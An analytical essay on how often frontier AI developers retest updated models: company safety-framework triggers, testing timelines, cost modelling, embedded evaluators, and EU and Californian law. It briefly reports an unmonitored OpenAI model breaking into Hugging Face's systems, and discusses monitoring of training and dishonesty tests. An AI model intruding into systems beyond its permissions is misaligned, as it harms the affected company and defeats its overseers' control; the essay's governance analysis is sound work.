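Developers can save money within a round by using one model's results to draw conclusions about another. OpenAI ran its most open-ended hacking evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the model was below the company's "Critical" risk level. It applied that conclusion to the smaller Terra and Luna because they did worse on simpler hacking tests. OpenAI therefore did not have to repeat the multi-day attacks on real software for those two models.

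### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives a fuller account). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

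OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Days later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained the reasoning further. The company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it had built automated evaluations that "can keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measured the right things.

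Companies can automate part of their safety testing without losing anything. Software can run a fixed set of questions overnight, even if the same work once took weeks by hand. The number of days testers have is also a poor measure of how much testing they do, since a large team with good tools can do more in a week than a small one in a month.

But the complaint also concerned work that is hard to automate. Testing properly whether a model can help with biological weapons can require special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, mentions a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. If OpenAI saved time by skipping this work, its tests may have understated what the newer models could do.

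The shortening was not a steady trend, at least for outsiders. The private red-teamers who tested GPT-5.6 a year later had about five weeks.

### Three late days at Anthropic

Anthropic's first safety policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said its teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This was the first of several changes to its rules on when to test.

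Three days in three months is a small overrun, and Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk. The disclosure does not include the length of a round, but it suggests that the deadline was close enough to affect the work. The company also admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Both take little computing compared with training a model, so Anthropic was probably short of staff time more than computing.

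Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, since a six-month interval halves the number of rounds of testing. The longer interval also lets more changes accumulate between rounds. Anthropic's reason is still plausible. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a company that tests often but badly may know less about its models than one that tests well half as often.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

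In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, a finished model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office. Officials were worried about the model's hacking abilities and were still building a framework for testing new models.

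On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. It had already been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview was meant "to allow for capabilities assessments", according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The newsletter *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reports that the Department of Commerce approved the public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

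The preview lasted 13 days, but the request may have caused a shorter or longer delay. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, though not under such tight restrictions, so some customers might have waited anyway. Most of the testing took place before the preview began, so the 13 days don't measure how long testing took.

OpenAI kept working on the safeguards in the meantime. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Between the preview card and the launch card, the share of dangerous hacking prompts that the monitoring system caught rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while the overall figure for hacking fell from 81.6% to 80.6%. OpenAI does not explain these changes.

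OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The delay harms these users in a way that no testing budget would show. That harm must be weighed against the harm attackers could have done with weaker safeguards, and nobody has measured either.

In August, about a month after the launch, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company assessed them again, put them in the same risk categories and gave them the same safeguards. Another five weeks of outside red-teaming before release would have had to start at about the time the July versions went on sale.

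### A year with twelve releases

Suppose a developer finishes a new version every month and tests each one before release. The figures below are illustrative. Two are based on GPT-5.6. The computing cost of a full assessment is close to the price estimated above for OpenAI's jailbreak search, and the 35 days are about as long as the model's private red-teamers had. The rest are assumptions, including a staff cost of $8,000 per person per week.

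| Per release (illustrative) | Full assessment | Abbreviated retest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Staff | 100 person-weeks, $0.8 million | 10 person-weeks, $0.08 million |
| Outside testers, including expert red-teamers' pay | $0.6 million | $0.02 million |
| Total | $2.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Wait between finished model and release | 35 days | 7 days |

The developer can fully assess all twelve versions, or fully assess two and give the other ten an abbreviated retest. Either way, it also spends $3 million a year designing and replacing tests.

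| Per year (illustrative) | Twelve full assessments | Two full, ten abbreviated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rounds | $28.8 million | $6.8 million |
| Cost including new tests | $31.8 million | $9.8 million |
| Staff time for the rounds | 1,200 person-weeks | 300 person-weeks |
| Delay, added up over all versions | 420 days | 140 days |

The rounds cost about four times as much under the stricter schedule, but the whole budget is only about three times as large, because the developer needs up-to-date tests under either schedule. The extra $22 million is modest for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but would be a heavy burden for a small developer. Finding the staff may be harder than finding the money, since 1,200 person-weeks is full-time work for about 26 people, many of them specialists.

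The delay can exceed 365 days because it adds up the waits of twelve different versions. It also shows that the rounds overlap. A new version arrives every 30.4 days and a full assessment takes 35, so each round is still running when the next should begin. In general, rounds overlap when

days per round > 365 ÷ releases per year

If a round of testing takes 35 days, a developer that releases eleven or more models a year will finish each version before testing of the previous one ends. With two testing teams, the rounds can run in parallel, and each version is held for only the 35 days of its own tests. With one team and twelve releases a year, the wait for testing to start grows by about 4.6 days with each release. The twelfth version then waits 50 days for its tests to start and reaches users 85 days after it was finished.

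The mixed schedule mostly avoids the queue. However, if the first version gets a full assessment, the second is ready on day 30, before the results for the first are complete. An abbreviated retest then would rely on a reference model that the developer had not finished assessing. The developer can wait five days or use an older reference.

Testing during training would shorten the wait. If testers spent the first two weeks of each full assessment on late checkpoints, each version would wait 21 days, and the yearly total under the stricter schedule would fall from 420 days to 252. But the testers would be just as busy, and the developer would have to show that results from the checkpoints also applied to the finished model.

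The outcome depends most on the length of a round. If a full assessment took only seven days, the time some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had in 2025, twelve of them would add up to 84 days of delay and would never overlap. The only reasons to abbreviate retests would then be money and staff. With five-week rounds, assuming twelve releases a year understates the difficulty. OpenAI's launches in autumn 2026 came 19 days apart on average, and at that rate two full assessments would be running at once most of the time.

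## Company rules on which changes require a full assessment

Developers usually write their own rules for which releases require a full assessment, so a developer with twelve releases a year might run twelve full assessments or only two. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for catastrophic risks and how they will respond to the results. These frameworks are good evidence of what a company has promised but weaker evidence of what it does, and the company can rewrite them.

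Companies have changed their retesting triggers considerably since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all initially promised to retest once effective compute had doubled, quadrupled or risen sixfold, depending on the company. At the end of 2026, all three rely mainly on their own judgement of whether a model has changed enough to matter.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It also required the tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

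The first version also asked for a safety buffer, meaning that tests had to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model barely passed, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next round of tests without reaching the danger level.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and kept the fourfold interval. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict a precise buffer. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish one, and judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. But the change removed the main reason for thinking the fourfold interval was safe, because without a known buffer nobody can show that a fourfold gain is too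 small to take a model from passing comfortably to being dangerous.

The same revision lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because Anthropic had found that frequent rounds crowded out better ones. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, still contained both triggers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first made a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if either of two things was true:

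- its results on automated tests in risky domains corresponded to at least four times the effective compute;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

If neither condition was met, no further testing was required, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order it. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of fine-tuning. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025.

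### Three releases at 1.8 times

Suppose a developer fully assesses one model and then releases three successors, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. Measured against the reference model, the gains are:

- first release: 1.8
- second release: 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 3.2
- third release: 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8

The third release passes the fourfold mark and needs a full assessment. As with Heron, comparing each model with its immediate predecessor would never trigger one, so the baseline in version 2.2 was the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment.

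For a steady gain of g per release and a threshold of T, the trigger fires at the first release n for which

gⁿ ≥ T, or n ≥ ln T ÷ ln g

With g = 1.8 and T = 4, the right-hand side is about 2.4, so the third release is the first to qualify. If g were only 1.2, the first to qualify would be the eighth.

The other two companies' early policies used different values of T. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The table applies the three thresholds to the same series of releases and ignores the calendar rules.

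| Threshold | First release that needs a full assessment | Its gain over the reference model | Largest gain released without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | Second | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023 to 2025) | Third | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Fourth | 10.5 | 5.8 |

The third release, at 5.8 times the reference, falls just short of triggering the sixfold rule, and the fourth is more than ten times the reference. This matters less if the developer tests before release, because the extra gain has not yet reached the public, but it matters more for models that staff use during development.

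No company published evidence that its number was right. The threefold difference between firms building similar products suggests the numbers were rough guesses, based partly on how much testing each company thought it could manage.

### Risk Reports and "significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, mentions the fourfold rule only in its changelog. Two duties have replaced the rule.

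Anthropic's Risk Report comes out every three to six months and covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group and justify the grouping, so a point release may get a paragraph in a larger analysis.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it does so when it concludes that the model's possible risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of all models analysed so far. The deadline in that case is 30 days after Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so a slow decision also delays the deadline.

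The policy does not define "significantly", and it has also changed which models a new model is compared with. Under version 2.2, a new model had to stay within a fourfold gain of the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment. Version 3.4 compares it with any model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card "or other public artifact". Anthropic publishes system cards with its launches, so the most capable model in that set will often be the immediate predecessor.

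In the example above, each release would then be 1.8 times the strongest analysed model. If Anthropic did not consider 1.8 significant, no release in the series would require a separate analysis. A fixed reference prevents this. Each release would still be examined in a system card, but a system card can rely partly on an earlier model's results, as the one for Opus 5 relied on the judgement of Fable 5, and version 3.4 does not specify which tests it must contain. Over several releases, a developer could compare each model with the previous one when only the first had received the full set of tests.

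The reporting schedule limits how long such a chain can grow. A Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after publication. A model deployed just after the first cut-off could therefore wait about seven months for a report that includes it. At its autumn 2026 pace, Anthropic would make roughly eight launches in that time.

The new arrangement is better in other respects. The fourfold rule covered only capability, while a Risk Report also has to cover safeguards, alignment and security, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also review the decisions it made between reports to use models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. A noteworthy change to the classifiers belongs in the next report, though it could never have triggered a retest under the fourfold rule.

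### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agent, including one used only by staff, that substantially extends what its systems can do;
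- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, that makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable";
- incremental updates or distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

This list covers more kinds of change than any compute threshold could. The browser and memory in the Heron example, which did not set off the trigger, would probably count as significant new features under this list.

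The rule for incremental updates is odd, though, because whether an update must be tested depends on the result of a test. OpenAI can find out that an increase was unexpectedly large only by measuring it, so in practice it must run some test on every update, and the framework doesn't specify which. Because of the word "unexpectedly", the rule also may not cover an update that OpenAI expected to be much stronger. The general rule would still apply if that update might reach a new threshold, and OpenAI could also classify it as a new frontier model. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to the company's top model after a 0.1 update, would fit either description.

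A framework built on thresholds also does little to address progress between them. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. If a model has reached High for biology and a safeguards report covers that risk, a more capable successor that remains below Critical does not, on a literal reading, trigger the framework for biology. Critical is the top level, and OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra there for cybersecurity in September 2026, so even a large gain in hacking ability cannot take a successor over another threshold in that category. Other parts of the framework would have to trigger an assessment of that successor, such as the promise to cover every frontier model released to the public.

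A covered model does not necessarily get a full assessment. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model and sets a warning score for each test in advance. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive" with expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The committee also decides whether ambiguous cases are covered.

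A footnote says that if a model did not reach the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises (stores in a more compact number format) from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is reasonable for dangerous-capability tests, since compressing a weak model rarely makes it strong, but less reassuring for alignment and refusals, which fine-tuning and quantisation can change without any gain in capability.

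### OpenAI's lighter checks and new review points

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company promises to update its report on a model sold in the EU if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further post-training, riskier uses or serious incidents.

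Every six months it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A company that released a stronger model every month could use the second exemption every time. The harm would be limited if each new model got its own thorough report, but how thorough that report was would again depend on how much it relied on the old one.

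The same document provides for "light touch" evaluations, for example when an updated model is released, to help OpenAI decide whether it needs a report update or more safeguards. This resembles the two-step arrangement in Anthropic's version 2.2, in which the result of a simpler check determines whether a more demanding one follows. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, so it does not commit to one for each update.

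In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports both events). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the 2025 framework in classifying Astra as Critical, although the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI appears not to have published the replacement yet.

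OpenAI has also added rules that apply before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, one of them requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, and this monitoring takes about 20% more computing. Reinforcement learning is the stage of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

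In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said it was building towards this requirement and had not yet codified it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Under a rule from November 2026, the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. Before and during internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

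This kind of trigger is easy to apply because it is clear whether a model has moved to the next stage. It also covers models that only staff use, which launch-based rules can miss. But an update to a model already on sale stays within the final stage. Unless OpenAI sends each new snapshot through the stages again, the November rule adds no assessment requirement when the company post-trains a model without renaming it or changes its system prompt.

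### Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's later frameworks dropped the sixfold and three-month figures. Under the wording METR collected in 2025, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The duty lasts until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

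The reference to performance is useful because a model can become more dangerous by getting better at something it could already do. But the end point leaves a gap. If Google launches a stronger model and keeps updating a cheaper one that is still on sale, the rule would no longer require a new risk assessment for the cheaper model. The dangerous-capability results from the stronger model's assessment may well carry over, since the cheaper model is probably less capable, but the cheaper model's refusals and alignment could still get worse.

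Numbers close to Google's original ones survive in Naver's policy.

In its February 2025 framework, Amazon promises to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their underlying capabilities. Because the rule depends on what an update could do, Amazon must decide whether to re-evaluate before it has test results. This is an advantage over OpenAI's wording on incremental updates, because a plausible risk is enough to trigger the assessment, without an unexpected result first. The rule does not cover updates that Amazon considers minor.

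Meta took a different approach in its framework of the same month, which it has since revised. During development, it compared a model's performance with what it expected of similar models, and treated that comparison, along with signs of particular dangerous skills, as a trigger for further evaluation. Forecasting helps because a developer understands a model less well than it thought if the model performs better than forecast. The developer would have to rely on the other signs to catch a dangerous model that performs as predicted.

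xAI set numbers for results in its framework of August 2025. For example, it aimed to keep the rate of dishonest answers below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A limit like this gives a clear standard for passing a test, but the company still has to decide which updates must take the test again.

### Numbers and judgement

A numerical trigger can miss any change that its number does not measure. Effective compute summarises how capable a model is, so it is close to useless for detecting weaker refusals, a new tendency to deceive or a flaw in a classifier. It is also hard to measure, because developers have to estimate it from capability tests, and this is harder when the gains come from better post-training.

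Small errors in the estimate can determine whether a full assessment is required. In the example, the second release had a measured gain of 3.2. If the true gain were 4.05, underestimating it by about a fifth would have let the developer skip the assessment. Developers also use their judgement to choose the tests behind the estimate, and outsiders rarely see how they reached it.

Still, a numerical rule makes violations easier to see. Anthropic could disclose in 2024 that it had finished a round of testing three days late because its policy set a deadline. It is hard to imagine a similar disclosure about "significantly more capable". Version 3.4 provides for an outside review of the company's compliance about once a year, covering only procedure. A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared within six months, but would have much more trouble showing that Anthropic should have called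 a particular model significantly more capable, because the policy sets no measure for that.

A strong advantage of judgement is that it can respond to changes nobody thought to put in a formula. When OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, for example, the risk can rise sharply even though compute stays the same. But the people making the judgement work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may also be mistaken. The clearest example of such a mistake so far is the unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with a firmer rule, tied to a named level of capability.

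I think version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has the best of these designs, though its numbers were poorly supported. A fixed threshold and a calendar set the minimum amount of testing, and the responsible executive could order more but had no stated power to order less. Discretion to add tests is much less worrying than discretion to skip them. The design would need triggers for safeguards and new tools as well as for capability, and the company would have to publish its estimate of the capability gain at each release. From a published series of 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8, anybody could see when a full assessment was due.

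### What the promises are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Most of the criteria come from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

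These scores are low partly because of the standard used. Aviation has had decades to work out what its rules should contain, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They graded whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so a company that tests carefully but publishes a thin framework would score badly. Some of the scoring was also subjective.

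The 54% figure is harder to dismiss, because every practice behind it already existed at some company. The study's criticism of discretionary language also applies directly to retesting. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, so an outsider could not predict what they would do. The grades date from 2025, when Anthropic still had its fourfold rule. OpenAI's later promise that it "may from time to time" run light evaluations is another example of discretionary language.

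A promise is also less reliable if the company can change it without anyone noticing. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of the same twelve companies' frameworks and compared what had changed with what each company said had changed. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how strongly it bound the company. He then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account would learn of each material change.

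The companies clearly announced about 36 of every 100 material changes. They mentioned another 34 only vaguely, for example by naming the general topic but not the direction of the change, and left out the other 30. The headline figure of 64% silent changes counts the vague mentions as silent, which is probably fair for someone trying to find out whether a retest is still required.

About 75% of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The method calls for some caution. The coding rules counted a change as weaker if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. A Claude-based system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows, and no other person coded them independently. His corrections mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which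 lowered the share that companies had left out altogether but did not affect the 64%.

Anthropic extended its deadline from three months to six, which weakened the commitment but did not necessarily make it worse, because the company gave a plausible safety reason. Its changelog records both the old and new intervals, so readers can judge that reason for themselves.

The end of the fourfold rule is harder to trace. Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Its list of versions has redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 3.0, the rewrite of February 2026. The changelog entry for 3.0 describes the rewrite as comprehensive and links to an explanation elsewhere. Readers have to compare the old and new policies to see exactly what happened to the triggers. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read because so much of it would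 have been marked, but a list of the removed commitments would have been short enough to read.

Other companies disclosed less. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Across the companies, Zhu also found nine framework files whose text had changed while the web address or version label stayed the same, so a dated copy is useful to anyone relying on a framework.

### Evaluators who stay between launches

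Every company trigger described here depends on information that the company holds. One response is to give outsiders ongoing access to it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

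Outside evaluators have usually tested models around launches. They get a model for a few days or weeks and may not see the next update until the company invites them back. Evaluators with standing access do not need a trigger to begin testing. They could ask why the company did not consider a point release significantly more capable, read the scores behind that decision, and notice post-training that never appeared in a changelog. They could also examine models that only staff use.

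Six people cannot repeat a full assessment every few weeks, so their work would be a poor substitute for testing each important release. They may be most useful for checking the company's decisions about when to test. Bank examiners also have the backing of a regulator with legal powers to demand changes, whereas METR can publish its criticism but depends on an agreement with the company for access.

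OpenAI followed in November with a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations work on site within an agreed scope, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The scope matters for retesting because an assessor asked to study one monitoring system may never see OpenAI's decision to give an update only a light check, while an assessor with a general right to look around could find it in the first week.

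## Laws and bills: which model changes create new duties

Governments can order a full assessment, while embedded evaluators can only object when a developer skips one. The European Union's AI Act applies to frontier models sold in the EU, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three American states with their own laws: California, New York and Illinois. These laws deal mainly with a model's launch. Their effect on later versions often depends on a word such as "substantially" or "materially", which the developer interprets first.

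### One model with many versions in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The company that puts such a model on the market must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and keep its technical documentation up to date.

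The EU AI Act does not define when an update produces a new model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after launch. The version number is irrelevant. If OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Sol by giving GPT-6 Sol more post-training, the two are one model under EU law. A release built on a new pretraining run is a new model, even if the company numbers it as a point release.

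The EU AI Act treats all versions of a model as one model, but its duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, so assessing the first version at launch is not enough. The Act does not specify how often or how thoroughly to test. Those details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

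### Light checks, full assessments and updated reports

The Code has two levels of testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the lower level as streamlined evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power the model uses when answering, or the tools and permissions it has (its "affordances"). Heron's new browser, which didn't set off the compute trigger, could therefore be a trigger point. But each developer chooses its own points and justifies them in its safety framework, so one that chose only compute and time would still miss the browser at this level.

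The upper level is the full process of identifying, analysing and reducing systemic risks. A developer must complete this process before putting a model on the market. The developer must repeat it if the assumptions behind its judgement that the risks were acceptable would no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into products has changed substantially or is about to. Light checks, monitoring after launch and reports of serious incidents can also lead to a deeper assessment.

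The result goes into a Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", a phrase OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework borrows. The Code's examples of what can undermine this case include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer and serious incidents. They also include better test methods that cast doubt on the old results, so a report can become out of date even if the model has not changed.

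If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment and report, it must finish both before putting the changed model on the market. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, subject to the three exemptions that OpenAI repeats in its framework.

According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an appendix to the Code also treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for testers to have for most risks and test methods. That is about four weeks, longer than the average gap of 19 days between OpenAI's launches in autumn 2026. A company releasing at that pace can comply if its assessments overlap, or if most of its releases do not need the full process. The same paper found that METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest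 documented window among recent models, and actively tested it for three.

### When a version counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code gives relief to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must be a safe reference. Normally this means that it has been through the full process, that the AI Office has its report, and that nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference's design, behaviour and safeguards, which the Code assumes when the developer built both models. The new version then has to meet three conditions:

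- The developer has no reasonable grounds to think that the ways the new model could cause large-scale harm differ materially from those of the reference.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from minor gains that would not foreseeably raise the risk in any material way.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

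The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A version might qualify on biological weapons risk, because its biology scores have not changed, but not on cyberattack risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full set of duties.

The most valuable exemption is from outside evaluation. Developers must normally have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless they searched early and found nobody qualified. A version that is similarly safe for a given risk does not need this outside testing for that risk. It can also be exempt from the six-monthly update of its report and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, from publication of the report's summary.

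The benchmark condition would stop the drift in the 1.8-times example, because none of those releases would have qualified. The minor gains it allows could still add up over many small updates if the reference moved forward each time.

The condition about known differences is weaker. A version can match its reference on every capability benchmark and still be more willing to help an attacker. A developer that has not tested for this knows of no difference, so it meets the condition and can skip the outside evaluation that might have found one. This exemption is much easier to defend if the developer also runs new alignment tests, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.

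The developer makes the first judgement at every step. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, gaining access to a model or ordering its withdrawal. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Because an update belongs to the same lifecycle, an older model seems to keep this extra time after further post-training. The Commission's other big revision of the Act, the digital omnibus proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems and left these model duties largely unchanged.

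### Companies that modify another company's model

For a business that fine-tunes somebody else's model, the Commission does use a number. The business becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. If the original has systemic risk and a business neither knows its training compute nor can estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A business that exceeds the threshold takes on the duties for models with systemic risk itself.

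Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The criterion spares small firms from assessing a model they barely changed, but it is a poor guide to safety, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's training to refuse. The Commission calls the criterion indicative, so it can consider other evidence.

The test does not apply to a company that updates its own model. If OpenAI doubled the compute behind a model by post-training it, it would still be the same model under EU law, and OpenAI would still have a continuing duty to reassess it.

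### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so an update can bring a model under the law for the first time. For example, a model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

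The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. For companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 leaves each large developer to define "substantially modified" and apply its own definition. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A vague definition is therefore safer for the company than a precise one, because a breach is harder to prove.

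The law also requires disclosure more than testing. A developer that ran only a few automated checks on a modified version could comply by publishing a short report on those checks, provided it had not promised more in its framework.

SB 53 may do more to stop companies from weakening their commitments without disclosing it. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that many companies had left such changes out of their own accounts, which may now be illegal. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries can cover versions that never go on sale.

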